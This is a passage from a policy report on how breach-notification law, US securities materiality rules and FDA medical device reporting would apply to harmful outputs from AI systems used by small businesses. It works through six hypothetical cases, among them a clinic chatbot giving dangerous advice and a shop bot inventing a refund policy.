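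The data protection authorities support both changes. In EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement from February 2026, the board and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions expected a much lighter burden "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data". Their support carries weight because regulators rarely ask to receive less information. They gave no figures, though, and according to the June note, the lack of an impact assessment had made the proposal harder to examine.

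The authorities are probably right about a single shop, because a regulator that receives a report of one misdirected chatbot answer will most likely file it without acting on it. But if the same faulty bot leaks a few addresses at each of 200 shops, every shop might reasonably judge its own breach to be below high risk. Each would note the breach in its internal record, a requirement unaffected by the presidency's list of changes, and no authority would see the pattern. The provider would see it, but the GDPR requires the provider to tell the shops, not the regulator.

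The Commission wanted the bill to create a single EU-level entry point for incident reports, but the Council prefers one in each member state, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council's draft would also create a common template for breach notifications. A shop owner could then send one form to one national address, which might help more than the extra 24 hours.

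### Evidence on whether notification works

American states adopted breach-disclosure laws in different years, so economists could compare changes in states that had passed a law with changes in states that had not. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti did this using identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, controlling for permanent differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

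That is a modest effect, and complaints measure it imperfectly. Most victims never complain to the commission. Breach letters may also prompt some people to complain, which would hide part of the benefit. Kesari's later figure of 10.1 percent, for laws that require a report to the attorney general, suggests that involving a regulator increases the effect.

In *More Than a Suspect*, Bisogni and Asghari (2020) modelled breaches and identity theft across US states from 2005 to 2017 and found that the two were correlated largely because big states have more of both. Breach notification laws still reduced identity theft slightly. They also found that when attorneys general publish the notices they receive, the wider security community learns about breaches. So the benefit of a report may depend on what the recipient does with it.

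Notification could make companies more careful or help people protect themselves. The evidence for self-protection is mixed. In a national survey published in 2016 by the research organisation RAND, 62 percent of people who had received a breach notice accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, but 44 percent had already heard about the breach from somewhere else. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, showed 413 people the breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had not known about 74 percent of these breaches. Some of the breached companies may never have sent a notice, and some people may have deleted theirs as junk.

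Over-notification has been a complaint since the GDPR began. In September 2018, the deputy head of the UK's data protection authority said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. Such calls are a nuisance for the regulator, but they also show that small organisations cope with a vague test by phoning someone. A reporting rule for AI would need a similar phone line and funding for it.

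Breach notifications have kept rising. The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of the European Economic Area and the UK counted an average of 443 a day in the year to January 2026, up from 363 the year before. The totals don't show whether there were more breaches or businesses reported more of them out of caution, and regulators do not publish how many of these reports led them to take useful action.

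Studies of the effects of American breach laws mainly measure identity theft, a financial crime that depends on the kinds of data listed in state laws. They are weak evidence about whether notification helps after an address leaks, and weaker still after someone receives bad medical advice. They do support the narrower claim that a simple duty to tell people can change outcomes a little when the recipients can do something practical in response.

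### The six cases under breach law

Five of the six cases fall outside all three models, because the harm comes from the information the system gave people or how it ranked them, not from who saw their data.

- Case A: The clinic has no breach to report, because the chatbot gave dangerous advice without exposing the patient's information to anyone.
- Case B: The agency has no breach to report, because the screener read only the CVs it was supposed to read, however unfairly it ranked them.
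- Case C: The shop has no breach to report, because an invented refund policy contains no personal data.
- Case D: The shop has a clear breach under the GDPR, which it must record and must report within 72 hours unless a risk to the customer is unlikely, though most American state laws would require nothing for an address and a list of orders.
- Case E: The directory has no breach to report, because the false conviction is personal data about the plumber but no security failure produced it.
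- Case F: The tutoring company has no breach to report, because the messages reached only the teenager they were written for.

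## What counts as material in securities law

Under breach law, a shop can often decide whether to report by counting customers and checking a list of data types. American securities law relies on judgement instead. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about "material" facts, roughly those important enough to matter to an investor's decision. The test depends on how important a fact is, whatever kind of event lies behind it. In principle it could cover bad medical advice as easily as a stolen database, which makes it a tempting model for AI incidents.

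### Three Supreme Court cases

The standard definition of a material fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and planned to take over the rest of the business. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued over what it left out, including that National's president also chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with the shareholder, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

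The Supreme Court found that standard too low and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would find the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information the shareholder has, but it need not be important enough to change the vote. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34 percent stake and knew that National had nominated five of the ten directors. Given that, the Court could not say that the chairman's other job was obviously important, so it left the question for trial.

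The Court worried that under a "might" standard, managers who feared liability for every small omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". But it also wanted judges to resolve doubts in favour of the people the law protects, because management controls what the statement says. Any reporting rule for AI would have to balance the same two concerns.

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied holding merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold in the meantime claimed that the denials had cost them money. Because merger talks often fail, the Court held that their materiality depended on the probability of the merger and its significance to the company. NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude, though the Court spoke of balancing them and gave no formula. Under this test,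 a 5 percent chance of an event that would end the company can matter more than a near-certain small loss. The test handles risk more precisely than the OECD's definition of a hazard, which requires only that harm be plausible.

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned how much evidence a company needs before a problem becomes material. Matrixx had received reports that some users of Zicam, its cold remedy, lost their sense of smell. Zicam products brought in about 70 percent of the company's revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*. Investors sued because Matrixx had not disclosed the reports. Matrixx replied that the reports were not statistically significant, meaning there were too few to rule out chance. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*,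 the company argued that a lower standard would push firms to disclose every complaint and flood the market with unreliable information.

The justices unanimously rejected this argument and kept the "total mix" test, as Morgan Lewis reports in *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors may too. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, the Court held that materiality depends on the "source, content, and context" of the reports. Investors drove Matrixx's share price down from $13.05 to $9.94 in one day in February 2004.

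Under the ruling, companies do not have to disclose adverse reports in every case, as Cooley notes in *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality in Life Sciences*. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* argues for reading the Court's remarks on causation narrowly, because such reports have limited value as proof that a product caused the harm. But an investor can reasonably care about a complaint long before anyone knows whether it is true.

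### A handful of complaints about an AI system

Suppose the bot in case F has held 200,000 conversations and three parents complain that it encouraged self-harm. Three complaints are almost no evidence of how often this happens, and the company has no comparison group. After *Matrixx*, a listed company could not dismiss the complaints as immaterial for those reasons alone.

Complaints about chatbots can be better evidence than the Zicam reports. A cold can take away someone's sense of smell, so a doctor had to work out whether the remedy was to blame. A transcript shows exactly what the bot wrote, so the only open question is how the message affected the reader. Even a very small firm can consider a complaint's source, content and context. For example, a parent's complaint with a screenshot deserves a faster response than an anonymous one-star review.

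Complaints about rankings are much weaker evidence. Somebody has to be rejected, so the agency can learn almost nothing from one woman's complaint in case B, and a statistical test is the natural tool for finding the bias. Under *Matrixx*, complaints need not be statistically significant to be taken seriously, but the ruling does not help a firm find a pattern that nobody has complained about.

None of these three cases created a duty to report incidents. In each, a company had made a statement and left out facts that arguably made it misleading. Harmful outputs can still be material on this basis. If a listed provider tells investors that its intake chatbot is safe without disclosing that it holds forty transcripts like the one in case A, the omission could be material. A company with no investors faces a looser equivalent, since Merken and Scarcella point out that the Federal Trade Commission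 can pursue firms that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems.

### Form 8-K Item 1.05

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, made materiality a reporting trigger, but only for cybersecurity. Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. The SEC (2023) added Item 1.05 to the form, requiring companies to disclose any cybersecurity incident they determine to be material.

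The definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* still gave unchanged in June 2026, has three parts:

1. There is "an unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones.
2. It happens on or through the company's information systems, including electronic systems that the company uses but somebody else owns.
3. It jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information in them.

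A company has four business days to report an incident, counted from the day it decides the incident is material. If it discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 November 2026 and decides on Monday 16 November that the intrusion is material, it must file by Friday 20 November. To stop companies from postponing the decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Deliberately putting off a board committee's meeting or rewriting internal procedures to allow more time would break that rule. A company that knows enough to judge materiality cannot wait for complete information. The Attorney General can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

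The filing describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the company. The company does not have to publish technical details that would hinder its response. When the incident happens at a supplier, the company discloses what it knows and generally need not inquire beyond its regular channels with the supplier. This is sensible for anyone who depends on other people's software, and a rule for AI deployers could copy it.

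The SEC refused to exempt smaller listed companies, though it gave them an extra 180 days to start complying. It reasoned that they face significant cybersecurity risks and that a single incident can hurt them more. But even a smaller listed company has shareholders and securities lawyers, and usually far more staff than a six-person clinic.

As of 2026, the Item 1.05 disclosure rule remains in force despite pressure to remove it. Five financial trade associations petitioned against it in May 2025, and in April 2026 they asked the SEC to rescind it or narrow it significantly, as Gharia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), responded to a wider review of company disclosures that SEC chair Paul Atkins opened in January. Atkins cited the warning in *Northway* about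 an avalanche of information, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026).

*A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) lists the rules the SEC had proposed by September, none of which changes Item 1.05. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns executive pay. A broader proposal on disclosure practices is still to come and could include changes to Item 1.05.

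### Why a harmful answer falls outside Item 1.05

Suppose the clinic in case A belongs to a listed hospital group. The chatbot runs on a system that the group uses, so the incident meets the second part of the definition. The other two parts are harder to meet. The group had authorised the chatbot to answer patients, and although it gave one patient a bad answer, nobody broke in, no patient's record leaked, and the chatbot stayed online.

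An invented answer probably falls outside the definition, which covers harm to the company's systems and the information in them. When the bot in case C invents a refund policy, the real policy on the shop's server doesn't change. A lawyer could argue that the invented answer is an accident and that false information damages "integrity", since the SEC generally considers an accidental occurrence unauthorised even with no sign of malicious activity. But the SEC's own example of an accident is a company that exposes its customer data by mistake, which fits only case D on the list.

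An AI system that can change records is more likely to meet the definition. If the shop's bot could edit the policy page and replaced the real text with its invention, it would be hard to deny that stored information was damaged, though still debatable whether the edit was unauthorised. If an outsider tricked the chatbot in case A into giving dangerous advice, it would be easier to show that something unauthorised had happened. The patient would receive the same message with or without the outsider, so a definition built for intrusions treats identical harms differently depending on how they came about.

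### One risk, two firms

Whether an event is material depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose a customer threatens to sue over something a chatbot wrote, and the company's lawyer estimates a 10 percent chance of a $2 million loss. The expected cost is 0.10 × $2,000,000, or $200,000. The table uses an assumed profit of 5 percent of revenue for each firm.

| Measure | Firm with $5 million in revenue | Firm with $5 billion in revenue |
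|---|---|---|
| Expected cost as a share of revenue | 4% | 0.004% |
| Expected cost as a share of profit | 80% | 0.08% |
| Full $2 million loss as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.04% |

By any of these measures, the large firm can ignore this risk. For the small firm, the answer depends on which measure its owner uses. The owner faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 percent of a year's revenue, which might close the business, even though the expected cost of 4 percent of revenue sounds manageable.

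Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5 percent is probably not material. Applied to the first row, it would let both firms stay silent. SEC staff, in guidance published in the Federal Register (1999), warned companies that relying exclusively on that or any other numerical threshold has no basis in accounting literature or law. That guidance concerns errors in financial statements, but the SEC also rejected a numerical trigger for Item 1.05. It reasoned that serious damage to a company's reputation may be hard to quantify, and that a theft of information may be material because it harms individuals, even if the direct cost is small.

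Without a fixed numerical threshold, companies have room to excuse their own errors. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting mistakes. In most cases, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin. They tended to acknowledge this and argue that other considerations mattered more. These errors may not be typical because they had already come up in correspondence with the SEC, but the result is a bad sign for a rule that lets each business judge the importance of its own failures.

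### Should small deployers use the same test?

A materiality test for AI incidents would screen out trivia without a list of harms that somebody has to keep updating. It would cover risks as well as completed harms, and after *Matrixx* a few complaints can be enough to meet it. If the deadline ran from the decision that an incident is material, a small business would also have time to find out what happened, although the rule would need a limit on stalling like the SEC's.

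Most small deployers, however, have no public investors. A clinic owned by two doctors has no outside shareholders to inform through a Form 8-K. A legislature could keep the test and send the reports to a regulator instead, but the test would still measure harm to the business. In case C, 300 customers lose a total of $12,000, which matters to the shop only if they complain, sue or stop buying. In *Matrixx*, the injury reports mattered to investors partly because Zicam made up most of the company's revenue. The same injuries from a minor product might not have been material.

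The SEC accepts that, under rules meant to protect investors, the same incident may be reportable for some companies and not for others. That result would be perverse under rules meant to protect patients. If a two-doctor clinic and a national hospital chain used the same chatbot, and it told one patient at each to ignore chest pain, the clinic might have to report and the chain might not.

Small firms would also find the test hard to apply. A hairdresser can't tell whether the chance of a lawsuit is 10 percent or 2 percent. Even listed companies, with lawyers to advise them, had trouble. In May 2024, SEC staff had to clarify that Item 1.05 was for material incidents only, because companies were using it for lesser ones (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, 2025). Greenberg Traurig suggests that the companies may have been afraid of being second-guessed.

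### The reasonable affected person

One repair is for a deployer to report a fact if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable affected person, rather than a reasonable shareholder, would consider it important in deciding what to do. *Northway* discusses a similar test that is conventional in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in choosing a course of action. The wording of that test is not limited to shareholders.

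The change would bring in all six cases. The patient would want to know that the advice was wrong, the 300 customers would want their $40, and the plumber would want the sentence removed. The deployer's size would no longer matter, so the clinic and the hospital chain would have the same duty.

Replacing the investor with the affected person would also lower the threshold a great deal. Most single errors are unimportant to an investor judging a whole company, but few customers would call a $15 overcharge irrelevant to them. Telling each of those customers is reasonable and easy, but reporting every case to a regulator would overwhelm it with minor reports. The affected-person test is therefore better suited to notices to individuals than to reports to an authority.

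Affected people also have less in common than investors, who mostly care about the value of their shares. Most customers would not mind the leak in case D, but it could endanger someone in hiding. A "reasonable" customer is an average of the two, so a test based on one could leave the person in most danger without a warning. The law could specify a reasonable person in that customer's position, but the shop rarely knows what that position is, which is also the problem it faces under the GDPR's risk test.

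Tying importance to a decision raises a further problem. *Northway* concerned a clear decision, the shareholder's vote. The patient in case A may already be in hospital, and the main decision left may be whether to sue the clinic. The notice would help the patient make that decision, which is why the clinic would rather not send it.

The biggest difficulty for a small firm may be uncertainty about the answer. The Supreme Court described materiality as a mixed question of law and fact, normally decided by a jury or by a judge sitting without one. A court can settle it before trial only if the fact is so obviously important that reasonable minds could not differ. A shop owner who guessed wrong about a reasonable customer might find out in court two years later. The test would also not help the agency in case B, which cannot weigh the importance of a pattern it has never looked for. Legislators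 would probably do better to ask the affected-person question themselves when drafting a list of reportable harms than to leave every receptionist to answer it.

### The six cases under Item 1.05

Item 1.05 applies to none of these businesses unless they are listed, so the verdicts suppose that they are.

- Case A: The clinic has nothing to file, because bad advice from a chatbot that it authorised to give advice is not a cybersecurity incident.
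- Case B: The agency has nothing to file, since a biased ranking does not threaten the security of any system or record, although a rejected applicant would certainly consider it important.
- Case C: The shop has nothing to file, and $12,000 would be immaterial to almost any listed company even if the invented policy did count as an incident.
- Case D: The leak is a cybersecurity incident, but one customer's address and orders would almost never be material to investors, so the shop would very likely file nothing.
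- Case E: The directory has nothing to file, because the false conviction harms the plumber without any unauthorised activity on its systems.
- Case F: The tutoring company has nothing to file under Item 1.05, though it could mislead investors if it called the bot safe and left out what it knew about the messages.

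## What counts as an adverse event in medical device reporting

Medical device reporting is based on harm to patients, whereas under securities law an injury matters only as far as investors would care about it. If an infusion pump or a piece of diagnostic software may have contributed to a patient's injury, somebody usually has to report it, even if only one person was hurt and the cost to the company was small.

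The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued final reporting rules for medical device manufacturers and importers in 1984. Congress extended the duty to hospitals and other "user facilities" in 1990 to get more complete reports, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). That extension makes device law the closest existing model for small deployers, because a hospital did not build its pumps and can't redesign them, but its staff see what happens to the patients.

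### What makes an event reportable

In the United States, *Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, Title 21, Part 803, 2021) requires a hospital to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" that one of its devices "may have caused or contributed to" a patient's death or serious injury. The rule's definitions make "caused or contributed to" broader than it looks.

Almost any information from any source can reasonably suggest an event, including a professional's opinion. A phone call from the patient's daughter could be enough, and the hospital doesn't need a statistical pattern or an expert's report.

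The causal link is just as loose, because the device only has to be a possible factor. The definition covers events that result from malfunction, poor design, manufacturing, labelling or user error. If a nurse misreads a correct number on a confusing screen and the patient suffers a serious injury, the event counts. Including user error would matter a great deal for AI systems, because their failures often involve people trusting wrong answers or misunderstanding correct ones.

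The threshold for a serious injury is much stricter. An injury or illness is serious if it is life-threatening, if it permanently impairs a body function or permanently damages a body structure, or if it requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent such permanent harm. Trivial damage doesn't count, even if permanent. A hospital stay alone doesn't count either, so a patient who is kept overnight for observation and diagnosed with heartburn has not had a serious injury.

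A hospital does not have to report an event if it has information that would lead someone qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that the device played no part in it. Doctors, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify. The hospital must keep the information that person relied on, much as HIPAA requires it to document a decision not to report.

Manufacturers and importers must also report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or to otherwise perform as intended. It is reportable when the device would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury "if the malfunction were to ...". The manufacturer assumes a recurrence and doesn't have to estimate how likely one is.

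This rule covers near misses, and it is more usable than the OECD's "could plausibly lead to". *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports in which a platform that lets staff watch heart monitors remotely failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The patients came to no serious harm, but another missed alert clearly could cause it.

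### Who reports, to whom and by when

The duties depend on the reporter's role, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases |
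| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Voluntary | 10 work days |
| Physician's office | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

User facilities are hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centres, and outpatient centres for diagnosis or treatment. They also send the FDA a summary of the year's deaths and serious injuries by 1 January, unless they had none to report. Importers are an interesting case for anyone who resells software, because they see failures without having designed the product. They pass malfunctions up to the manufacturer and leave it to deal with the FDA, a duty that was still in force in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations'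 *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

Suppose a hospital nurse learns on Monday 2 November 2026 that a triage tool may have contributed to a patient's heart attack. The hospital has ten work days to tell the manufacturer, which gives it until Tuesday 17 November, skipping weekends and Veterans Day. If the hospital reports on that last day, the manufacturer has until 17 December to tell the FDA, 45 days after the nurse found out. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to report directly to the FDA by 17 November.

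Forty-five days is a long time if the tool is still giving other patients the same advice. The manufacturer's deadline drops to five work days if it learns, including from its own trend analysis, that an event requires action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The FDA can also require five-day reports by written request. The shorter deadline was made for situations like that of a provider holding forty similar chatbot transcripts from 200 clinics.

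The deadline runs from awareness, and Part 803 specifies whose awareness counts. For a hospital, the information has to reach medical personnel, who include licensed staff, people with a professional or scientific degree, and any employee whose job is to receive medical complaints. A billing clerk who reads an alarming transcript doesn't start the deadline unless she handles such complaints. For a manufacturer, any employee's knowledge of a reportable event is enough. A similar definition for AI deployers would settle much of the argument about when a business "discovers" a chatbot's message, though a business with three staff would probably have to count all of them.

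The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts the reporting duty on manufacturers and sets shorter deadlines. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involves a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 if it poses a serious threat to public health. The AI Act later adopted the same three numbers.

### What a user facility is spared

A hospital has to report only what it reasonably knows, meaning what is in its documents or what it could learn from a reasonable follow-up on its own premises, and need not investigate further. The manufacturer must investigate every event, evaluate the cause and obtain whatever the hospital's report lacks. If the manufacturer can't complete the report, it has to explain why and describe how it tried to get the missing information.

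This suits a business that uses software it can't inspect. The clinic in case A could describe the event in a page and leave the provider to explain it.

The regulation also addresses small businesses' fears of admitting fault and being named publicly. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the reporter caused the event, and the reporter is free to deny it. The FDA may not publish the identity of a user facility that reports, although it can pass it to the manufacturer and to certain government bodies, and can reveal it when enforcing the reporting law. These rules don't stop a patient from suing, but they greatly lower the risk that reporting an event will put a six-person clinic in the news.

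The duty still requires a user facility to have written procedures for spotting and reviewing events, keep a file on each one for two years, and let FDA staff inspect and copy the files. Hospitals already employ people who do this office work, but a small deployer such as a hairdresser does not.

Part 803 leaves out many of the smallest medical businesses because a physician's office does not count as a user facility. The term "physician's office" includes the offices of dentists, chiropractors, optometrists and nurse practitioners, as well as school clinics and employee health clinics, and it very likely includes the clinic in case A. The exemption depends on the type of practice instead of its size, so a group practice with forty doctors has no duty to report, while a tiny nursing home does. If the aim was to spare businesses that lack staff, headcount would have been a better test.

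The exemption loses less information than it might seem to, because manufacturers must report what they learn from any source. A dentist who phones the maker of a faulty device to describe a serious injury does so voluntarily, with no form or written procedure, but the manufacturer then has 30 days to tell the FDA. Requiring small deployers of AI to make such a call would be a very light duty, provided that the company receiving it had its own duty to report and someone to take the call.

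### How much of the harm gets reported

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it. People underreport problems and sometimes report them inaccurately, and nobody verifies that the device was at fault. The agency also doesn't know how often each device is used, so three hundred reports about one glucose meter could mean that the meter is defective or that many people use it.

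Much of the missing information never leaves the hospital. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45 percent had come across an adverse event involving a device (16 studies, 4,881 people), but only about 17 percent had ever reported one (17 studies, 5,373 people). The results varied a great deal between studies, and a nurse who told the risk manager may have answered that she had never filed a report, so the true gap could be smaller. Given these numbers, it is still hard to believe that a legal duty alone makes people report.

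Voluntary reporting also has problems. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that in health care it had left gaps in the record and data that nobody could compare. They recommend that governments combine mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary ones and with reports from the public. Medical device reporting already has all three, since patients can report directly to the FDA, but the record still has gaps.

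Manufacturers have compliance departments and a clear deadline, so they ought to do better at reporting adverse events. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic et al., 2025) tested this with a cross-sectional study of reports to the FDA, comparing the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after that. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. The press release's opening figure of more than 1.2 million late reports apparently includes about 685,000 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have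 been on time. Excluding those, about 16 percent were late.

Even the 16 percent figure may be too low. The FDA's database doesn't mark which reports were due within five work days, as MedTech Dive points out, so a five-day report filed on day 20 would have counted as on time. The data also can't show why manufacturers were late or whether the delays harmed anyone.

More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices. In principle, the FDA could fix much of the problem by pressing three companies to report on time. A regulator of AI deployers could not do this, because its late reporters would be thousands of shops and clinics that each owed it one form. This is a strong argument for making the provider responsible for meeting the regulator's deadline.

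### What the reports show about AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by 5 December 2025, and only 2.5 percent had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay (2026). With so little testing on patients in advance, problems should show up in reports from use, but for most devices nobody has filed any.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 36 had any adverse event reports. Of their 489 reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. The other 655 devices may have been safe, since most were radiology tools whose output a doctor checks, or doctors may have overruled errors without recording them.

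Recalls help to choose between these explanations. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports, against 26 of the 655 without, so the reports are informative. But Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both the American reports and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. Of 903 devices, 826 appeared in neither source, including about half of the devices that companies had recalled (22 of 43). The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, which will have missed a few.

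The reports that do exist often lack basic details. Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports on 823 AI-enabled devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose app, accounted for 594 of them. No report gave the location of the event. Seventy-three percent omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general, and 32 percent omitted the date of the event. Manufacturers sometimes asked users for the missing information and got no reply. A short AI incident form with every field completed is therefore more useful than a long one with gaps.

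Babic and colleagues also found events in the wrong category. Both deaths in their sample were of people who used the glucose app, and neither family's account gave a reason to blame it. In another report, a patient's heart analysis came back negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and a scan showed that the result was wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst rather than the software.

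Babic and colleagues regard this last report as misclassified because the device itself did not cause the injury. That seems too strict. Part 803 counts user error, and a manufacturer that waited to establish the cause would often miss the deadline. Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used a device had one of the strongest links with recall. These problems were associated with roughly triple the recall rate, although the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from no effect to a tenfold increase. A rule that excluded human mistakes would lose some of the most useful reports.

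Researchers also struggle to find the reports that concern AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale et al., 2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases around the world and found that most do not tag devices as AI-enabled. The FDA keeps a separate list of these devices by hand. To find adverse events, Ong and colleagues had to start from products they already knew, collect their product codes and then screen everything with similar codes. A tick box for AI on the reporting form would have saved them most of that work.

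### Failures that no single patient reveals

A device report describes one event, usually involving one patient, but many failures of AI systems are visible only across a large group. Babic and colleagues discuss several that do not fit the FDA's categories.

A diagnostic tool can be badly wrong without any single patient's record showing it. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The tool is badly wrong, since about 80 should have had the disease. But one healthy patient isn't evidence of a malfunction, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. No nurse looking at individual records would have a reason to file a report.

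Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome that the tool predicts. A triage tool trained on general hospital admissions may rank patients badly in intensive care, where the same readings can mean something else. Covariate shift is a change in the patients alone, as when a tool trained mostly on obese younger men is used on thin older men. In both cases, the software's answers get worse even though the software has not changed since its approval.

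A tool can also be unstable, producing different results for two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way. Babic and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer tool that responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for pale patients. A doctor would have to compare two patients to notice this.

One proposal is for manufacturers to send quarterly updates on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, along with checks on how well the device performs for different groups. Manufacturers should do this work because a clinic sees too few patients to detect drift and does not know when the manufacturer retrains the model.

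Failures can also go unreported because nobody is hurt or complains. If a triage tool is useless, for example, doctors may stop looking at it. The manufacturer then doesn't learn of the problem, and the next hospital buys the same product.

### When the device is a general chatbot

Part 803 covers only medical devices, and whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker sells it for. A company that markets a symptom checker to patients would have trouble denying a medical purpose, but one that sells a general chatbot can say it never offered medical advice, even if people ask the chatbot about chest pain every day.

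The clinic in case A might have made its own intake tool by giving a general chatbot instructions and a list of questions. The chatbot's developer would then have a good argument that it had not sold a medical device. The clinic would arguably be the manufacturer, but Part 803 exempts licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own patients, and the clinic is probably a physician's office anyway. Quite possibly, nobody in the chain would have to report anything.

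Even if a general chatbot counted as a device, it would be hard to say when it had malfunctioned. An engineer can measure whether an infusion pump delivers the flow rate on its label, but a general chatbot has no specification for how to answer a question about chest pain. A dangerous answer doesn't contradict a label that makes no medical claims, so the provider can narrow its duty to report by claiming less. A small clinic could argue that the answer was still a malfunction under wording such as "otherwise perform as intended", but it would probably lose.

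A broad reading of "malfunction" could instead produce too many reports. If a chatbot often told people with chest pain to wait, someone would probably die, so each such answer might count as a reportable malfunction, and a popular chatbot could give thousands of them. The FDA has had this problem with ordinary devices, and since 2018 it has let some manufacturers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. An AI regulator could accept similar summaries from providers.

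User facilities report only harm to their own patients, meaning people they are diagnosing, treating or caring for. Someone who types her symptoms into a hospital's website chatbot, follows its advice and never comes in may not be a patient. The limit made sense when devices were physical objects in a ward. For a chatbot on a public website, the rule would have to cover anyone affected.

The harm threshold would also need to change outside medicine. Device law can restrict itself to death and serious injury because those are the main harms from devices such as pacemakers. Most AI systems at small businesses do other kinds of harm, such as lost money or a ruined reputation, which a looser causal test would still not cover. For a small deployer, the useful features of Part 803 are its low standard of certainty, its limited duty to investigate and its rule that most reports go to the company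 that can fix the product.

### The six cases under Part 803

- Case A: If the chatbot is a medical device and the patient's condition was life-threatening, the provider must report within 30 days of learning that the advice may have contributed, while the clinic, as a physician's office, may report but doesn't have to.
- Case B: The agency has nothing to report, because a CV screener is not a medical device and losing a chance at a job is not a physical injury.
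- Case C: The shop has nothing to report, because its bot has no medical purpose and its customers lost only money.
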